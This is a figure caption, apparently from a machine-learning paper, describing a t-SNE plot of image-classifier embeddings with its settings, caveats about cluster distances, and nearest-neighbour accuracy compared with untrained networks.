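> This t-SNE plot shows 2,000 held-out images (last hidden layer, perplexity 30, seed 1; four more seeds are in the supplement). Gaps between clusters are not to scale. In the full embeddings, the average cat and dog embeddings are no closer together than those of most other pairs of classes. Nearest-neighbour accuracy is 92% (95% interval 91% to 93%), compared with 85% to 88% for 20 untrained networks. No intervention has tested which differences affect the predictions.
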